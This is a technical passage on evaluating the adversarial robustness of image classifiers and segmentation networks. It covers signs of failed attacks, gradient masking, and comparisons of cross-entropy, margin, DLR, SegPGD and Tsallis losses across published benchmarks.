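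These limits can expose a weak attack immediately. Shaeiri and colleagues also trained an MNIST network for ε = 0.5, and it scored 80% against the PGD attack used in training, which they recognised should be impossible. PGD with 1,000 smaller steps reduced the accuracy to 30%. A version with 2,000 steps that followed the gradient itself, not just its sign, reduced it to between 14% and 20%, which is still above the limit. The adversarial loss reached 0.6 during training at this budget, and 1.2 when they trained again with a more careful attack. Both are well below 2.30, so neither attack was close to the true maximum. Replacing every digit with a grey square would have been a stronger attack than any of these, and it needs no gradient. Their network for ε = 0.4, by contrast, lost hardly any accuracy when they strengthened the attack.

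At ε = 1 the attacker can turn any picture into any other. A larger budget adds nothing, so the exact robust accuracy and loss curves are both flat from there on. Robust accuracy is zero unless the classifier assigns every possible picture the same label, because otherwise the attacker can always choose a picture that gets a wrong label. The loss stays at the highest value it can take anywhere in the input space.

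### Exact curves never turn back

A larger budget ε allows every perturbation that a smaller one allows, so exact robust accuracy can't rise as ε grows, and exact loss can't fall. If measured accuracy rises or measured loss falls, the attack at the larger budget must have missed a perturbation that the attack at the smaller budget found.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which tests attacks on classifiers for paper ballots, reports an extreme case of attack failure. When APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, maximised the cross-entropy loss, one network's accuracy was 0 at ε = 64/255 but 45.3% at ε = 255/255. The larger budget allows every perturbation the smaller one does, so the true robust accuracy at 255/255 must also have been 0. When APGD instead maximised a loss based on differences between logits, no model's accuracy rose with the budget.

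The obvious fix is to carry every perturbation forward, so that an error found at one budget also counts at all larger ones. *When Normalization Selects the Sign* (2026), an audit of quantum attention models, does this with the loss. It also keeps the separate PGD runs, and in 5 out of 40 cases their loss did not rise steadily with the budget, which is evidence that PGD sometimes missed the maximum. Carrying perturbations forward guarantees that the loss never falls as the budget grows, so the absence of a fall in the corrected curves is not evidence of a strong attack.

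A curve can be badly wrong even if it never reverses direction. For example, an attack that leaves every image unchanged produces perfectly flat accuracy and loss curves.

### Checks for a failed attack

The checks Carlini and colleagues recommend mostly involve allowing larger perturbations, running the attack for longer or using a different attack method, then seeing whether accuracy falls.

Raising ε can help distinguish a real plateau from a failed attack. An attack with no limit on its budget should succeed on every input, since it can turn the input into a picture of something else. If accuracy never reaches zero as ε grows, something is wrong with the attack, unless the classifier always gives the same answer. A real plateau ends when ε becomes large enough to cause errors on more inputs, while accuracy under a failed attack may stay flat even at budgets where robustness is impossible.

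An attack can be given more time by adding steps and starting points at the same perturbation budget. If doubling the number of steps lowers accuracy, the first run had not converged. Carlini and colleagues suggest that gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet at 8/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, but they cite a case that needed a million. They also cite earlier work in which using at least ten random starting points was effective.

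A different method means an attack that doesn't use gradients. Some of these attacks estimate a useful direction from the classifier's outputs, and the simplest try random perturbations. They use less information than PGD, so they should do worse, both on average and on nearly every input. Finding errors that PGD missed is strong evidence of gradient masking, in which the gradients don't provide a useful direction for PGD to follow. For random search, Carlini and colleagues suggest trying a few hundred thousand perturbations on each of about a hundred inputs.

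One item on their checklist is to verify that a larger budget strictly increases the attack's success rate, but this check can mislead when a plateau is real. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) also lists a success rate that doesn't grow with the budget among its five warning signs. (The others are single-step attacks that beat iterative ones, attacks without access to the network that beat attacks with full access, attacks with an unlimited budget that succeed less than 100% of the time, and random sampling that finds errors.) Yet even a perfect attack on the ten-input classifier would succeed no more often at ε = 1.9 than at ε = 0.3. A flat stretch is a good reason to run the other checks, but it doesn't show that the attack has failed.

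*Keep It Real* (2025) ran the large-budget test by applying a 400-step PGD attack with a high ε to classifiers that compress and reconstruct each picture before classifying it. Every model failed except Hyperprior, whose apparent robustness the study attributes to gradient masking. The study also treats failure at a high ε as a sign that the robustness measured at a smaller ε is more likely to be genuine. This inference is reasonable but limited, because an attack that succeeds with a very large budget may still miss errors close to the original picture.

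Several researchers have nevertheless treated the absence of the five warning signs as enough to rule out obfuscated gradients, meaning gradients that mislead an attack. *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024) is a fairly typical example, and concludes that its method does not cause them. Under PGD with 20 steps, the defended network's accuracy was 43.65%, 10.70%, 0.49% and 0% at budgets of 8, 16, 32 and 64/255. Accuracy was 76.31% under a single-step attack and 59.17% under perturbations made for another network, so both were weaker than PGD, as expected. For each image that PGD failed to get misclassified, 100 random perturbations also failed. These results make a gross failure unlikely, but they can't establish that the method causes no obfuscation.

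Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found a defence that shows none of the five signs even though its apparent robustness comes from misleading gradients. The defence adds random noise inside the network. On 100 ImageNet classes at ε = 4/255, an adversarially trained network scored 50.94% under PGD without the noise and 60.60% with it. When they averaged the gradient over 25 random draws of the noise at each step, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.50%, lower than that of the network without noise. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes four more defences that show none of the five signs but have overestimated robustness. For one of them, an unlimited attack succeeded on every input, while PGD at the normal budget succeeded on only 40.14%.

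Carlini and colleagues warned that their list was neither necessary nor sufficient. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, reports that no single procedure yet handles deterministic, randomised, multimodal and agentic systems together.

### Finding out why an attack failed

A drop in accuracy under a stronger attack shows that the first attack was weak, but not why. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) identifies six ways a gradient attack can fail and gives an automatic test and a repair for each.

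| What goes wrong | Test | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the classifier has no usable derivative | The gradient is zero, or computing it returns an error | Use a simple substitute for that part's derivative |
| The gradients are too noisy to follow | The loss varies by at least 10% on average among 100 very close points | Average over many random draws |
| The attack passes an error but returns a later point that is not one | An error appears along the path but not at its end | Return the best point on the path |
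| The attack stops too early | The last 10 steps still account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Take more steps or larger ones |
| The attack targets a substitute that lacks part of the defence | The result fools the substitute but not the real classifier | Attack the complete defence |
| The attack is stuck in a region with no errors | An attack with no budget limit also fails | Change the loss that the attack follows |

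Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in the four most-used attack libraries could return the wrong point. This mistake can make accuracy look too high, because the attack may pass through a point that fools the model but return one that doesn't.

They then repeated the evaluations of seven published defences, using 100 test inputs for each. A defence that combined several networks scored 48% against PGD with 10 steps but 0% with 100 steps. Defensive distillation, which makes the network's output probabilities so extreme that the gradients break down, fell from 95% to 1% when the attack used the logits directly. A network with a very noisy loss fell from 67% to 9% after three repairs, and some tests still indicated a problem, so even 9% may be too high. Two sound evaluations served as controls. An undefended network scored 0% and an adversarially trained one scored 48%, and no test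 indicated a failure for either.

Their results for six more recent robust classifiers are harder to interpret. They ran an attack with no budget limit on ten inputs per model, and it failed on all ten for one model and on between two and five for each of the others. They called all six evaluations unreliable. An attack with no limit could turn the input into a picture of another class, so one that fails must have got stuck. But this doesn't tell us whether those inputs have errors within 8/255, the budget at which the models had scored between 47% and 90%. Some of those scores may be close to the true robust accuracy. Pintor and colleagues also point out that a better attack may still lower the accuracy even if none of the six tests finds a problem.

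### What a rising loss can diagnose

If the loss rises with ε while accuracy stays flat, the attack is changing some inputs in a way that raises the loss, so it isn't stuck on every input. But it may be stuck on all the inputs that the model still classifies correctly.

The mean loss can't distinguish a failed attack from a real plateau, as the ten-input classifier illustrates. Suppose an attack works perfectly on the six inputs with small margins but gets no useful gradient on the four with margins of 20, and leaves them unchanged. At ε = 2.5, the measured accuracy is 40% and the measured mean loss is 13.80, while the true values are 0% and 15.80. If the last four inputs instead had margins of 200, a perfect attack would also give 40% and 13.80 at ε = 2.5, and these values would be correct. In both cases, the measured mean loss rises by 6 per unit of budget from ε = 1 onwards.

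A flat loss is ambiguous too. The attack may be stuck everywhere, the classifier may round its pixels or ignore its input, or the budget may already cover the whole input space. Only a loss that falls as ε grows is unambiguous, and it means the attack is weak.

It is more useful to look at the inputs that are still correct and record their margins as well as their losses. When a margin shrinks from 20 to 10, the loss on that input rises from about 0.000000002 to 0.00005, a change too small to notice in an average. The margins do separate the two imagined cases, because the perfect attack lowers the margins of 200 to 190 at ε = 1 and to 175 at ε = 2.5, while the failed attack leaves the margins of 20 unchanged. Unchanged margins don't prove that an attack failed, though, since a classifier that rounds its pixels would also have unchanged margins under a perfect attack. A larger budget or an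 attack without gradients is the natural next test for those inputs.

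## Can an attack that maximises cross-entropy miss errors that exist?

If the classifier has three or more classes, an attack can find the highest cross-entropy loss within its budget and still miss an error, because the perturbation with the highest loss may leave the prediction correct. This differs from most of the failures in the previous section, where the search got stuck, stopped too early or returned the wrong point.

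### The argument from the upper bound

Robey and colleagues argue that cross-entropy suits the defender but not the attacker. Cross-entropy divided by log 2 is never smaller than the zero-one loss, so a defender who lowers it also lowers an upper bound on the error rate. An attacker who raises it only raises that bound, which doesn't guarantee more errors.

Their example compares two possible outputs of a classifier with K classes. With ten classes, the first output might give the true class a probability of 0.11, one rival 0.09 and the other eight classes 0.10 each. This prediction is correct, and its loss is −log 0.11, or 2.21. The second output gives the true class 0.49, one rival 0.51 and the other classes zero. This prediction is wrong, but its loss is only 0.71. As the first output approaches a ten-way tie and the second a two-way tie, their losses approach log 10 (2.30) and log 2 (0.69).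 An attacker who can produce either output and wants the highest loss will choose the correct prediction and miss the error. The two altered cat pictures, with losses of 0.940 and 0.820, show the same effect with a smaller difference in loss.

In an appendix, Robey and colleagues give a small linear classifier for which a single input can lead to both kinds of output. It takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and has three classes with logits −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. The true class is the first, the input is (0, −1), and the attacker has an ℓ2 budget of 0.8.

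| Point | Input | Logits | Cross-entropy loss | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0, −1) | 1, 0, 0 | 0.551 | 1 |
| Highest loss within the budget | (0, −0.2) | 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.970 | 0.2 |
| Smallest margin within the budget | (0.57, −0.43) | 0.43, −0.57, 0.57 | 0.920 | −0.13 |

Raising x₂ lowers the true class's logit, which reduces its lead over both other classes. Raising x₁ raises the third class's logit but lowers the second's by the same amount, so at first it hardly changes the loss. An attack that maximises cross-entropy therefore uses the whole budget on x₂, and the prediction stays correct. Splitting the budget between x₁ and x₂ would cause an error, because the third class's logit would then exceed the true class's.

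The smallest perturbation that causes an error on this input has size 1/√2, or about 0.71, but the perturbation with the highest loss doesn't cause an error until the budget reaches 1. As the budget grows from 0.71 to 1, an attack that maximised cross-entropy perfectly would find a higher loss but no error, even though the classifier is no longer robust on this input.

### How far the argument goes

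The problem can't occur with two classes, because the loss then depends only on the margin and rises as the margin falls. A perfect cross-entropy attack on the ten-input classifier would therefore find every error.

With K classes, a correct prediction always has a loss below log K, as the first section explained, so an exact maximiser can miss an error only if the highest loss within the budget is below log K. (If a tie counts as correct, the highest loss may also equal log K.)

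Any errors the attack misses must also be narrow. If no perturbation within the budget reaches a loss of log K, no rival class's logit can exceed the true class's by log(K − 1) or more, because that lead alone would raise the loss to at least log K. This limit is 2.20 for ten classes and 6.91 for 1,000. In a linear classifier, once the budget passes the distance to error, the nearest rival's lead grows by L per unit of budget, where L is the dual norm of the difference between the two classes' weights. An exact cross-entropy attack can therefore overestimate the distance to error by at most log(K − 1)/L, which is 0.22 for ten classes and L = 10. A deep network has no fixed L, so its plateau could last longer under such an attack.

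Robey and colleagues also state that the highest loss can be "arbitrarily large" while the attack produces no error. This is false for cross-entropy with a fixed number of classes K, because the loss of a correct prediction stays below log K. The losses in their example become large only because K grows. The statement is true of some other surrogate losses with K fixed, such as twice the squared distance between the logits and a target of 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. This loss is at least 1 on every error, so it is an upper bound on the zero-one loss, but it is about two million for a correct prediction with a true-class logit of 1,000 and all other logits at zero.

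Maximising cross-entropy can miss an error because the loss adds up a term for every rival class, so several rivals just behind the true class can produce a higher loss than a single rival that has overtaken it. The problem does not come from using an upper bound on the zero-one loss. Applying the two-class formula to the margin m in a problem with any number of classes, then dividing by log 2, gives log(1 + e^(−m))/log 2. This is also an upper bound, but maximising it always finds an error if one exists.

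### When the gradient rounds to zero

A cross-entropy attack can also fail because it never gets near the highest loss. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, trace one cause to the formula for the gradient. With z for the logits, p for the probabilities and y for the true class, it is

∇ loss = (p_y − 1)·∇z_y + Σ p_i·∇z_i,

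where the sum runs over the wrong classes. If the classifier is very confident and correct, p_y is close to 1 and every other p_i is close to 0, so all the weights in this formula are tiny. Computers store numbers with limited precision, and the result can round to exactly zero.

In the ten-input classifier, the four inputs with margins of 20 give the wrong class a probability of about 0.000000002. In the 32-bit arithmetic common for neural networks, 1 minus this probability rounds to 1, so the true class's logit gets zero weight in the gradient. Above a margin of about 104, the wrong class's probability also rounds to zero, and the whole gradient becomes zero. This can happen with only two classes, whether or not an error exists within the budget.

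The size of the logits can affect whether the attack finds errors, even though it does not affect robustness. Multiplying every logit by 10 leaves all predictions, and therefore robust accuracy, unchanged, but makes the probabilities far more extreme. Croce and Hein tested this on a published CIFAR-10 defence by running 100 steps of PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 on 1,000 test images, with the logits divided by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. Without division, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack was ineffective. Dividing the logits was enough to give a much more accurate estimate of robustness.

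However, dividing the logits can also change which perturbation has the highest loss. When the logits are large, the leading rival dominates the sum in the cross-entropy formula, so maximising the loss comes close to minimising the margin. In the two-input example, doubling all three logits is enough to make the exact maximiser find the error. When the logits are very small, all the rivals count about equally, and the attack lowers the true class's logit relative to the average. Dividing the logits to avoid rounding can therefore make it more likely that the perturbation with the highest loss is still classified correctly.

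Lee and Chandrakasan compared dividing the logits with another remedy, which computes the loss for the class the network ranks second, instead of the true class, and then lowers it. When the network is confident, the second-ranked class has a probability near zero, so the gradient keeps a weight near 1 and the attack raises that class's logit relative to the true class's. The second method generally worked better. On a network trained on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, it cut accuracy under a single gradient step from 19.78% to 3.36%, and under PGD from 2.02% to 0.40%.

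Large weights alone can cause the rounding, because they increase the differences between logits. On a small CIFAR-10 network trained without a penalty on large weights, the remedy lowered accuracy by 8.71 points under a single-step attack and 0.87 points under PGD. With the penalty, it lowered accuracy by 4.48 and 0.19 points.

### Losses built from the margin

Attackers can avoid both problems by using a loss whose sign depends on whether the prediction is right. The simplest is the margin loss, which Carlini and Wagner used in 2017:

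margin loss = max(z_i over the wrong classes) − z_y.

This is the margin with its sign reversed, so it is positive when the network makes an error. It depends only on the logits of the true class and the highest-scoring wrong class. Its gradient is the gradient of that wrong class's logit minus that of the true class's logit, each with a weight of 1 however confident the network is.

The margin loss still grows with the scale of the logits, and Croce and Hein point out that an extreme scale could in principle still mask the gradient. They therefore proposed the difference-of-logits-ratio loss, or DLR:

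DLR = −(z_y − max(z_i over the wrong classes)) / (z_(1) − z_(3)),

where z_(1) and z_(3) are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying all the logits by the same number changes the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so the loss stays the same. Adding the same number to all of them has no effect either. The denominator is positive unless the three largest logits are equal, so DLR has the same sign as the margin loss. For a correct prediction it lies between −1 and 0.

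The cat pictures show how the three losses differ:

| Version | Logits (cat, dog, rabbit) | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0, 1.0, 0.0 | 0.408 | −1.0 | −0.50 | cat |
| Original, logits × 10 | 20, 10, 0 | 0.00005 | −10 | −0.50 | cat |
| Altered, A | 1.0, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.940 | −0.2 | −0.67 | cat |
| Altered, B | 1.0, 1.2, −2.0 | 0.820 | 0.2 | 0.06 | dog |

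An attacker choosing among these versions by cross-entropy picks A, which the model still classifies correctly. The other two losses are highest for B, which the model misclassifies. DLR is lower for A than for the original, even though A has a smaller margin, because the third class in A also scores close to the true class. Maximising DLR favours points where only one wrong class scores close to the true class.

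### One rival at a time

Robey and colleagues prove that maximising the margin loss is the same problem as finding an error. For each rival class j, they define M_j as the rival's logit minus the true class's logit, so a prediction is wrong when at least one M_j is positive. If the largest M_j over all rivals and all allowed perturbations is positive, the perturbation that reaches it makes the classifier wrong. If it is negative, the true class has the highest logit under every allowed perturbation, so no error exists. The proof needs no assumption about the classifier, because it only restates the definition of an error.

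Their attack, BETA (for "best targeted attack"), searches for a separate perturbation against each rival and keeps the one with the largest M_j. This helps because the rival that leads at the start may not be the easiest to push above the true class. An attack that targets only the current leader can use up its steps on a class that never overtakes the true one.

Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, had already built an attack that tries several target classes, and explained when it is guaranteed to find the best perturbation. According to Robey and colleagues, that theory covers only linear functions. In practice the attack also worked on deep networks, and took first place on the public leaderboards that Mądry's group kept for its own models. It reduced the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to 44.03% with perturbations of up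 to 8/255, and the MNIST model's to 88.36% with perturbations of up to 0.3.

The equivalence holds for exact maxima, but BETA, like PGD, searches for them with gradient steps, so it can still get stuck and miss errors.

### How many errors the attacks miss

Robey and colleagues tested an 18-layer CIFAR-10 network, adversarially trained with 10-step PGD, at a perturbation budget of 8/255. Its accuracy was 45.91% under 40-step PGD and 43.64% under 10-step BETA, so the longer PGD attack missed errors on at least 2.27% of the test images.

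But BETA took 10 steps against each of nine rival classes, so it used more than twice as many steps in total as the PGD attack. APGD, the version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, reduced the same network's accuracy to 44.36%. The study tested the best and final checkpoints from seven training methods, and BETA left accuracy higher than 40-step PGD did in two of the 14 cases. One was the final checkpoint of the same PGD-trained network, which scored 40.21% under BETA and 39.45% under PGD.

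Robey and colleagues also trained networks on BETA's perturbations, reasoning that a network learns too little from a training attack that misses errors. Accuracy under 40-step PGD fell from 45.91% at the best checkpoint to 39.45% at the end of training for the PGD-trained network, but only from 45.22% to 45.00% for a network trained with 10-step BETA. They take this as evidence that the wrong objective causes the decline, known as robust overfitting. However, BETA training also takes more gradient steps per image, which could contribute to the smaller drop. At their best checkpoints, the two networks had nearly the same accuracy under APGD, at 44.36% and 44.32%.

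#### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to need no tuning by the user. It counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail:

- APGD on cross-entropy, with 100 steps.
- APGD on a targeted form of DLR, with 100 steps against each of nine target classes.
- FAB, a minimum-norm attack, also with nine target classes.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and may query the classifier 5,000 times.

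APGD starts with a step of twice the budget. At set checkpoints, it halves the step and resumes from the best point so far if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. It gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported in all but two cases, and by more than 10 points for 13 models.

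On nine leading CIFAR-10 models, BETA with 30 steps came within 0.17 points of AutoAttack and ran about five times faster on average. APGD on targeted DLR, also with 30 steps, matched or slightly beat BETA on all nine. When an attack targets the incorrect classes separately, the choice between these two margin-based losses seems to matter little, at least on models like these.

Le and colleagues ran several attacks on the CIFAR-10 network mentioned in the first section, and on 18-layer networks for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with a separate budget for each image. The figures are accuracy under attack, in per cent:

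| Data set | Classes | ℓ∞ budget | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Minimum-margin attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 8/255 | 58.39 | 57.58 | 56.01 | 55.54 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 8/255 | 33.55 | 28.85 | 27.90 | 27.68 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 4/255 | 29.34 | 27.34 | 25.66 | 25.26 |

Accuracy is 2.85, 5.87 and 4.08 points lower under AutoAttack than under the cross-entropy attack, but we can't attribute these gaps to the loss alone. AutoAttack includes a cross-entropy attack and adds other losses, nine target classes, a minimum-norm search and a search without gradients. It also took 104 minutes on CIFAR-10, compared with 5 for the cross-entropy attack. The extra time isn't essential, because the minimum-margin attack, which optimises a margin objective, came within half a point of AutoAttack on all three data sets in 2 to 5 minutes.

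#### Changing only the loss

A fairer test keeps the search method fixed and changes only the loss. Croce and Hein ran APGD with each of three losses, using the same number of steps, on 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness. Average accuracy was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with DLR. Replacing APGD with the best-performing version of ordinary PGD raised these averages by only 0.8 to 1.9 points, so the loss made more difference than the step-size rule. For models trained for ℓ2 robustness, the three losses performed about equally well.

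Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, made a similar comparison on newer networks. They gave APGD 100 steps and changed the loss. The networks below all have the same 28-layer design, and the ℓ∞ budget is 8/255:

| Data set | Classes | Cross-entropy | DLR | Cross-entropy start, then DLR | Targeted DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
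| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 70.28 | 68.23 | 67.67 | 67.29 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 10 | 68.27 | 66.21 | 65.11 | 64.02 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 44.06 | 39.59 | 39.00 | 38.81 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 37.43 | 32.52 | 31.44 | 31.28 |

Switching from cross-entropy to DLR lowered accuracy by about 2 points with ten classes and by 4.5 to 5 points with 100 or 200. This fits the argument about log K, since more classes leave more room for a correct prediction to have a high loss, but the support is weak because the data sets differ in many other ways. Le and colleagues' ImageNet results, with 1,000 classes, don't continue the pattern. DLR was stronger than cross-entropy by 2 points on the 18-layer network but weaker on a 50-layer one (41.70% against 40.86%). In Al-Najjar and Jelasity's own results, the gap on CIFAR-10 was only 0.59 points under an ℓ2 budget of 128/255.

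Cross-entropy is still useful for part of the search. Al-Najjar and Jelasity got better results from DLR when they used cross-entropy in a short initial phase, which added almost no computation. The reverse order was much weaker, leaving robust accuracy at 69.55% on CIFAR-10. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) found the margin loss the most reliable on average but worse than cross-entropy on some models. Combining cross-entropy with either of the other losses in one run always beat using any single loss. Adding cross-entropy helps because real attacks rarely reach the exact maximum of a loss, so their success also depends on the path the gradient leads them along.

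Even with the same search method, changing the loss changes both the location of the maximum and the gradients the search follows. Accuracy alone therefore can't show why a cross-entropy attack missed an error, but the losses on individual inputs can help. Suppose a cross-entropy attack stops at a correct prediction and another attack finds an error within the same budget. If the error has a higher cross-entropy loss than the stopping point, the first attack missed it because its search did not reach the maximum. If the error has a lower loss, the attack may have missed it because it was maximising cross-entropy, although an error with a higher loss than the stopping point could exist elsewhere within the budget.

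## What happens when one perturbation must fool many predictions at once?

In ordinary image classification, the attacker chooses a separate perturbation for every image. Raising the loss on an image that the classifier already gets wrong does not reduce accuracy further, but it also does not weaken the attack on other images, because each has its own full budget. When many predictions depend on the same perturbation, or the attacker has to divide one budget among many images, any budget the attacker uses to make existing errors worse is unavailable for causing new ones.

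Suppose a network labels each pixel of a photograph as road or sky, and an attacker must choose between two perturbations of the whole photograph. The first raises the loss on a misclassified pixel from 5 to 9. The second lowers the true class's probability on a correctly classified pixel from 0.6 to 0.4, which raises its loss from 0.51 to 0.92. An attacker maximizing total loss will choose the first, because it adds 4 to the loss and the second adds only 0.41. But only the second lowers accuracy, and it requires a much smaller change in the network's output. It reduces the correct pixel's logit margin by 0.81, while the first reduces the misclassified pixel's margin by 4.01.

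On a single image with two classes, an exact cross-entropy attack never misses an error. With a shared perturbation, it can.

### Why the wrong pixels dominate

Semantic segmentation labels every pixel of an image. A driving system might use it to separate road from pavement and pedestrians. One image can have more than 100,000 pixels, and a single perturbation affects all their predicted labels. Researchers usually report the share of pixels labelled correctly and the mean intersection over union (mIoU). The intersection over union for a class is the number of pixels correctly assigned to it, divided by the number that belong to it, are assigned to it, or both. The mIoU is the average over classes.

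The simplest attack runs PGD on the cross-entropy loss averaged over all pixels. *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (Croce, Singh and Hein, 2023) explains why this attack is weak, using the gradient of the loss on one pixel. As in the previous section's formula, the derivative with respect to the true class's logit is p_y − 1, where p_y is the true class's probability, and the derivative with respect to any other logit is that class's probability.

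The squared length of this gradient lies between (1 − p_y)²·K/(K − 1) and (1 − p_y)² + (1 − p_y), where K is the number of classes. Both bounds grow as p_y shrinks, so the pixels that are most wrong have the largest gradients. PGD adds up all the pixels' contributions and keeps only the sign of each entry in the total, so each step depends on how large the contributions are relative to each other, not on the overall size of the gradient.

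With two classes, the gradient's length is exactly √2·(1 − p_y). A misclassified pixel with a loss of 5 has a gradient about 2.5 times as long as that of a correctly classified pixel with p_y = 0.6, and 99 times as long as that of one with p_y = 0.99. The gradient's length stays below √2 however large the loss becomes, so a pixel with a loss of 9 has hardly more influence on the next step than one with a loss of 5. Both still influence that step even though they are already misclassified.

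Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) report the effect in *SegPGD*. They attacked an adversarially trained network and recorded the loss separately for correctly classified and misclassified pixels at every step. The misclassified pixels accounted for most of the total.

### Giving the wrong pixels less weight

SegPGD, the attack that Gu and colleagues proposed, gives the two groups of pixels different weights. With N pixels, its loss is

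(1 − λ)/N · Σ(loss on correct pixels) + λ/N · Σ(loss on wrong pixels), with λ = (t − 1)/(2T)

at step t out of T. At the first step λ is 0, so only the correct pixels count. By the last step it is close to 1/2, and the two groups count almost equally.

Keeping λ at 0 throughout works worse because once the attack ignores a misclassified pixel, later steps may change its predicted label back to the correct one. Gu and colleagues found that small fixed values of λ had a similar problem, particularly after the attack had fooled most pixels.

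The tests used PSPNet, a common segmentation network, on Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs, with 100 attack steps and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. For a network adversarially trained with 3-step PGD, mIoU was 13.89% under plain PGD and 9.67% under SegPGD. For one trained with 7-step PGD, the scores were much closer, at 16.97% under plain PGD and 16.20% under SegPGD.

Croce and colleagues tried two other losses. The first, masked cross-entropy, is the ordinary loss on correctly classified pixels and zero on misclassified ones, so it has the same risk of pixels changing back. It also makes progress hard to measure, because a pixel's loss drops to zero when the attack on it succeeds. They used APGD, whose step-size rule depends on the loss, so they applied the mask only when computing the gradient.

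The other loss is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Here it compares the network's probabilities with a distribution that puts everything on the true class. Writing p for the true class's probability, their formula simplifies to

JS = log 2 + ½·[p·log p − (1 + p)·log(1 + p)].

This loss is 0 at p = 1 and approaches log 2, or about 0.69, as p approaches 0. Worsening the existing error on one pixel now raises the loss by only 0.02, while causing a new error on the other raises it by 0.11, so an attacker maximising this loss causes the new error.

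The gradient of this loss also vanishes as p approaches 0. Croce and colleagues point out that this is a drawback in a loss for image classification, because it makes very confident wrong predictions hard to change. They tried their new losses in adversarial training and found no improvement over cross-entropy.

*Uncertainty-weighted Loss Functions for Improved Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Maag and Fischer, 2023) uses a more cautious mask, which sets a pixel's loss to zero only if the network gives the wrong label a probability of at least 75%. Less confident errors stay in the loss, because a perturbation aimed at other pixels could easily reverse them.

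### Moving the attack's focus

Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *TsallisPGD*, use a family of losses with an adjustable parameter q:

loss_q = (1 − p^(1−q)) / (1 − q).

As q approaches 1, this loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy. For any other q, its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^(1−q). When q is below 1, this factor is close to 1 for confident correct pixels and close to 0 for confident errors.

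With two classes, the gradient is longest at p = (1 − q)/(2 − q), which is 0.75 for q = −2 and 0.5 for q = 0. With more classes, this formula gives the peak of a lower bound on the gradient's length. TsallisPGD raises q steadily from −2 to 1, so it first focuses on pixels that the model classifies correctly with fairly high confidence, and it ends with plain cross-entropy.

The table compares the size of the derivative with respect to the true class's logit for three pixels in a two-class problem. Only the ratios within a row matter.

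| Loss | Correct, p = 0.99 | Correct, p = 0.6 | Wrong, p = 0.0067 (loss of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.010 | 0.400 | 0.993 |
| Masked cross-entropy, or SegPGD's first step | 0.010 | 0.400 | 0 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.003 | 0.118 | 0.017 |
| Tsallis, q = 0 | 0.010 | 0.240 | 0.007 |
| Tsallis, q = −2 | 0.010 | 0.086 | 0.0000003 |

All four alternatives reduce the influence of the wrong pixel. They differ more in how much influence they give the very confident correct pixel. Under masked cross-entropy, that pixel has one fortieth of the influence of the pixel at 0.6, but under Tsallis with q = −2 it has about one ninth.

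### How much accuracy the attacks remove

Matyasko and colleagues compared the losses using the same search, 300 steps of APGD from one random start, so their results show the effect of the loss more clearly than a comparison of complete attacks would. The table below gives the percentage of pixels that adversarially trained networks labelled correctly. Cityscapes contains street scenes, and ADE20K contains varied images with 151 classes, including the background.

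| Network, data set and accuracy without attack | ℓ∞ budget | Cross-entropy | SegPGD | Jensen-Shannon | Masked | TsallisPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, Cityscapes (94.9) | 0.5/255 | 42.2 | 36.2 | 29.2 | 26.2 | 27.3 |
| UPerNet, Pascal VOC (92.7) | 4/255 | 89.0 | 88.7 | 88.7 | 89.2 | 88.7 |
| UPerNet, Pascal VOC (92.7) | 8/255 | 77.2 | 73.0 | 74.0 | 73.8 | 72.8 |
| UPerNet, Pascal VOC (92.7) | 12/255 | 53.1 | 35.9 | 38.4 | 31.5 | 30.7 |
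| Segmenter, ADE20K (69.1) | 4/255 | 57.0 | 55.5 | 55.6 | 56.8 | 55.4 |
| Segmenter, ADE20K (69.1) | 8/255 | 39.8 | 34.3 | 34.4 | 36.0 | 34.0 |
| Segmenter, ADE20K (69.1) | 12/255 | 19.8 | 10.4 | 10.7 | 9.8 | 9.1 |

On the Pascal VOC network, TsallisPGD's advantage over cross-entropy grows from 0.3 points at 4/255 to 4.4 at 8/255 and 22.4 at 12/255, as expected from the gradient argument. At a small budget most pixels are still correct, so little of the cross-entropy gradient comes from pixels that are already wrong. As the budget grows, more pixels become wrong and the cross-entropy attack falls further behind.

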